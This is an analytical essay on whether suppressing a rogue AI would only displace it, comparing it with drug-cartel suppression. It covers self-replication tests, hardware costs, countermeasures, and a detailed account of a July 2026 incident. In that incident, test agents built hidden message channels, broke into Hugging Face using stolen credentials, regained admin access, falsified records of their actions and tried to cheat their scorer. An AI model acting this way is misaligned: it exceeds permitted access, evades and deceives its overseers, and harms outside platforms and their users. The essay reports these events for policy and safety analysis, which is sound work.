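These tests are better at ruling out self-replication than at proving it. A model that fails one necessary step probably cannot replicate, but one that passes every step separately might still fail at the whole. A model that succeeds at each of four stages 80 percent of the time would get through all four in 41 percent of attempts (0.8⁴). If attempts were independent, ten of them would give it a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but whatever stops one attempt is likely to stop the others. The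 institute also simulated some outside services, such as payment processors, and these simulations do not investigate suspicious customers as a real bank would. The results are about a year old, so the failures they recorded are weak evidence about current models.

Hardware is a more concrete obstacle. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists an Alibaba model from July 2025 with 235 billion parameters. The model is open-weight, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 235 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about half an hour. Running the model is harder because the weights would fill three data-center chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice the model needs a fourth for its working memory. If such a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, four cost about $7,200 a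 month, which a modest online fraud could bring in.

Moving one copy of the AI is quick, and keeping it running is affordable. It is harder to obtain the weights, if the developer has not published them, and to stay on someone else's machines undetected.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws with their safeguards reduced. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

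*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which staff of the research organizations METR and Redwood Research carried out inside OpenAI, describes how the agents cooperated. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating.

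#### Two small relocations

The agents had already lost their message board once. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a service meant for installing software. Their activity caused an outage in early July. OpenAI's security team took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which erased the notes. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were passing messages through the rebuilt service by a different method.

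This resembles a booter that comes back at a new address, but it is a poor test of suppression because nobody was trying to suppress the message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know it existed. The company then ran the same kind of test on a model it had trained while the notes and internet access were available. The tendency to look for other agents was probably in the model's weights by then, so clearing one channel could not remove it.

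On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the service. These successors needed only the files, whereas the groups that followed the Cali cartel relied on people who had worked for it. But the new agents were also running on OpenAI's computers, so they gained the earlier agents' access to one company's systems without gaining a way to operate outside it.

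#### What crossed to other platforms

Commands, messages, login credentials and data travelled between OpenAI and other companies. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and copied some private data. They relayed traffic through an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform, and stored material in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. The model behind the agents stayed on OpenAI's hardware, and OpenAI's summary does not mention any copy of its weights leaving the company.

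Hugging Face noticed the attack and dealt with it before anyone at OpenAI knew who was behind it. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator it had identified. The investigators could not find out why so many stopped at once. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped, partly because the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

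OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the breach, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. In the meantime, agents had returned to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July set off an investigation. Early on 20 July, OpenAI writes, its staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models and locked down the weights, but six days later they found one more version still running.

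That leftover version is relevant to the premise that suppression is always incomplete. OpenAI owned or controlled the computers involved and had the legal right to stop the model, yet it needed ten days after the alert to find every running version. A government searching the hardware of many companies, some of them abroad, would have a much harder job.

#### Why this was not independent survival

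The agents acted outside anyone's control, but they did not keep themselves running. OpenAI did that for them.

| Requirement | The July agents | An independent copy |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | OpenAI provided it | Would have to rent or steal it |
| Income | They needed none | Would have to earn or steal enough to pay for hardware |
| Weights | OpenAI ran the model for them | Would need a copy it could load elsewhere |
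| Host | OpenAI, which did not know what they were doing | Would need an owner who agreed or did not notice |

The July agents also do not seem to have been trying to survive. METR describes agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin or end their own runs, because the results would help the others. But this behavior let the group's work outlast its members. The agent that started the main message board handed its research to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer then directed much of the cheating. A group like this could persist even if no agent in it were trying to survive.

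Surviving independently on the same scale would have been expensive. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits over six days, largely to have AI agents read the records, which works out to about $2 million a month. This is only a rough guide, because the price includes OpenAI's margin and reading records is a different job from hacking. Still, petty fraud could fund a single copy but probably not a thousand agents.

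OpenAI's usual safeguards would have made the behavior much rarer. In a test the company built afterwards, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service. This is OpenAI's measurement of its own product, and it is no reason to expect the same of open-weight models, whose users can run them with whatever instructions they like.

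Outsiders have checked some parts of this account more thoroughly than others. METR's staff received about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the staff left much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July, and the agreement excluded the extent of the security breach and the company's response. The account of how the incident ended therefore comes from OpenAI and the advisers it engaged. The agents under investigation had also found a way to falsify the record of their own actions, and METR saw this in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The falsifications it found were small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to spot. It is reasonable to believe that no copy escaped, since neither company has described one and the agents had no evident reason to create one, but METR could not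 confirm this.

### How soon a replacement could appear

Locking down one company's weights does not stop other companies from publishing theirs. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The best of them was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI had estimated the lag across all capabilities at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

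Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones come from comparing their test scores. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index of capability, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so the lag for any one model is quite uncertain. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn an estimated lag of four months into nearly eight. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for these tests sometimes run them badly.

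If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, then by early 2027 they will match what closed models on the market could do in July 2026. Matching the model behind most of the attack may take longer, because that model was an unreleased prototype. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short account by one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling to customers. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities "soon".

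Epoch AI has also tested GLM-5.3, a downloadable model. The model took security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This shows skill at attacking software, but not that the model could find its own hardware and income, or that it would try to without someone telling it to.

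A person who uses an open-weight model to break into computers is an ordinary criminal. The model becomes a rogue AI only if it continues on its own after its user loses control of it or deliberately lets it go. Publishing the weights makes this easier because it removes the need to steal them, and stealing them is one of the four abilities in *RepliBench*. It also makes a complete takedown impossible in practice, since nobody knows how many people have downloaded the model.

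The lag also limits what a company gains by securing its weights. Even if the company prevents every theft, a downloadable model of similar ability may still appear within a year. That delay is worth having because it gives defenders time to fix the flaws that such a model would exploit.

These replacements would be successors to the suppressed AI rather than copies of it. Chinese and American companies publish models to win customers and prestige, and their schedules do not depend on whether OpenAI has locked away a prototype. Almost none of this would count as displacement under the definition used for cocaine. A government could suppress a rogue AI without causing it to relocate and still face a similar system half a year later.

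Open-weight models also helped stop the attack. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had begun reconstructing the intrusion with its own open-source models before the two companies had been in touch. Restrictions on publishing weights would make some defenders depend on the companies whose models they might have to investigate.

### Where the comparison with cocaine fails

A trafficker who loses a pilot has to find another, pay him more and hope that he is competent. A rogue AI could replace a lost copy of itself with one that has the same skills and needs no recruiting or training, so it could recover faster than a cartel. But copies also share weaknesses. Once investigators learn to recognize how one copy behaves, they can look for the same behavior in the others, whereas the 400 or so small firms that followed the Cali cartel each had its own habits.

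Other traffickers replaced the cartels because customers were still willing to pay for cocaine and a shortage would have raised the price. Suppressing a rogue AI creates no comparable shortage, because nobody is looking to buy what the July agents were doing. The exception would be a rogue AI that supported itself by selling something, such as break-ins to order. Its customers would look for another supplier, but they would probably find a criminal with an obedient model before they found another rogue AI.

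Hardware is the biggest difference in the authorities' favor. Coca needs only land and labor and grows on remote hillsides, while a large model needs expensive chips that come from few manufacturers, mostly sit in data centers and use a great deal of power. The chips' owners keep accounts and usually notice when someone else is using them. This advantage shrinks over time, because smaller models reach the same level of ability. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. Abilities that require a data center in 2026 may be available on a gaming computer in 2027, although the best models of 2027 will still need a data center.

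#### Whether the leakage formula applies

The leakage formula estimates how much of a lost supply other producers replace and how much buyers go without as the price rises. A rogue AI that copies itself has no price to respond to, so the formula doesn't apply. The AI's recovery depends on how many copies the authorities missed and how fast those copies can obtain more hardware.

Suppose each copy can start two more every month, and the authorities shut down 99 copies out of 100. The survivor grows to 81 copies after four months and 243 after five. The authorities would have to shut down two of every three copies every month to stop the growth. But if the survivor cannot get more hardware, there is still only one copy after five months, or none if its host notices it. How much the takedown achieves therefore depends on the real growth rate, which nobody knows and the tests of self-replication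 do not measure.

Successors don't fit the formula either, because they would mostly appear whether or not anyone had suppressed the first system.

The leakage formula does apply, at least roughly, to developers who move to another country, because they sell their services in a market. Suppose a strict country and a permissive one supply the same customers, and the permissive one has 30 percent of the market. Companies in the strict country cannot expand, and customers cut their use by 1 percent when the price rises by 1 percent. If output in the permissive country grows by 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, the leakage rate is 0.6/(0.6 + 1), or about 0.38. If a lack of chips holds that growth to 0.2 percent, the leakage rate falls to 0.06. These numbers are invented, but they show why control over chips could matter more to this kind of relocation than the strictness of the rules.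 The leakage rate covers only AI services and doesn't measure the risk of losing control of a model, since a single developer might lose control of one within a month of moving even if many others never do.

### Suppressing it everywhere at once

If partial suppression only moves a rogue AI, one response is to act everywhere. In a paper for the RAND Corporation, Vermeer explored three ways to do this: detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area; shutting down the global internet; and sending specialized AI systems to hunt the rogue one.

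Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a news summary of the study, reports that none of the three is reliable. The pulse could provoke nuclear retaliation. The internet has no central switch, and shutting it down would do enormous economic damage. A shutdown would also leave the weights intact on disk, so a copy could restart once connections returned.

These findings support the premise that suppression will be incomplete, but Vermeer examined only measures with global reach that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice. Cloud companies and governments could work together to shut down data centers one by one without setting off a nuclear weapon. Ordinary steps of this kind ended the July incident, when Hugging Face closed its systems to the agents and OpenAI stopped the runs and removed the accounts.

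That was possible because both companies cooperated and the agents had not spread to independent hardware. A copy in a country that wanted to keep it, perhaps to study it or use it against others, would be harder to suppress.

### Which measures attack which premise

#### Keeping the weights in

Developers can use security measures to try to stop a rogue AI from relocating at all. After the incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the affected models into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. By late August 2026, it required automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or evaluation. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but this estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI had improved the monitor after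 studying what the agents did.

An alert helps only if someone acts on it. An internal team saw signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, another alert led staff to the test itself, and they advised that it did not have to stop. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Fully automatic shutdown was still a goal in August.

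#### Controlling the chips

Hardware controls would make it harder for a rogue AI to find the resources it needs elsewhere. Proposals include monitoring shipments of advanced chips, recording who owns them and building in features that reveal their location. A rogue AI that depended on a large cluster would then have fewer places to go, and developers who wanted to escape strict rules would have trouble getting chips abroad.

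Such controls would have done nothing in July, when every chip running the model was where its lawful owner had put it. They also stop restricting a given level of ability once a model with that ability can run on a consumer graphics card. They are most useful against the largest systems and against developers who relocate, because both need many chips.

#### Checking cloud customers

Identity checks at cloud companies make it harder for a copy to rent hardware, and the models in the first round of *RepliBench* often failed them. The July agents avoided the checks by using the accounts of people who had already passed. They collected login credentials that users had left exposed online and took over an application that required no login. A check when a customer opens an account cannot prevent this, so cloud companies would also have to watch for sudden changes in how customers use their machines,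 which is more intrusive and produces false alarms.

Even so, stolen access is less secure for a rogue AI than its own account, because the rightful owner sees the bill and can change the password, as Hugging Face did with two of the stolen credentials before it knew who had taken them. Customer checks therefore seem more useful for stopping a copy from staying than for stopping it from getting in.

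#### Sharing reports of incidents

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its own agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. The two companies compared findings and soon realized they were investigating the same event.

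Participants in a simulated White House meeting, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, reached a similar conclusion when asked to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Above all, they needed to know where the attack came from before they could decide how to deal with other countries. Shared reporting makes the premise of incomplete coverage less likely to hold, because authorities can shut down a system only on platforms where they know it exists.

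The outside investigation in July depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The company chose the period, agreed to the list of questions and could remove non-public information. METR's staff acknowledged that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had influenced some of their decisions in drafting the report, though they stand by its conclusions. A legal duty to report would reduce this pressure, but it would not help when a developer fails to notice an incident, as OpenAI did for about a week.

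#### Agreements between countries

International agreements are the only one of these measures aimed at all three premises. They could commit governments to shut down a rogue system on request, track chips and apply similar rules to developers, so that a rogue AI would gain less by moving abroad. They also have the most demanding condition for success. Windle found that every government that had suppressed its drug crops saw this as in its own interest. Governments might see shutting down a rogue AI the same way if it attacked everyone, but they might not if it damaged only a rival. That damage could also be hard to distinguish from an attack ordered by a government.

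An agreement can be useful without including every country. If the AI needs a large cluster, only the countries with large clusters have to sign. But if it can run on a gaming computer, even an agreement signed by every country would not be enough, and the authorities would have to rely on finding copies faster than they multiply.
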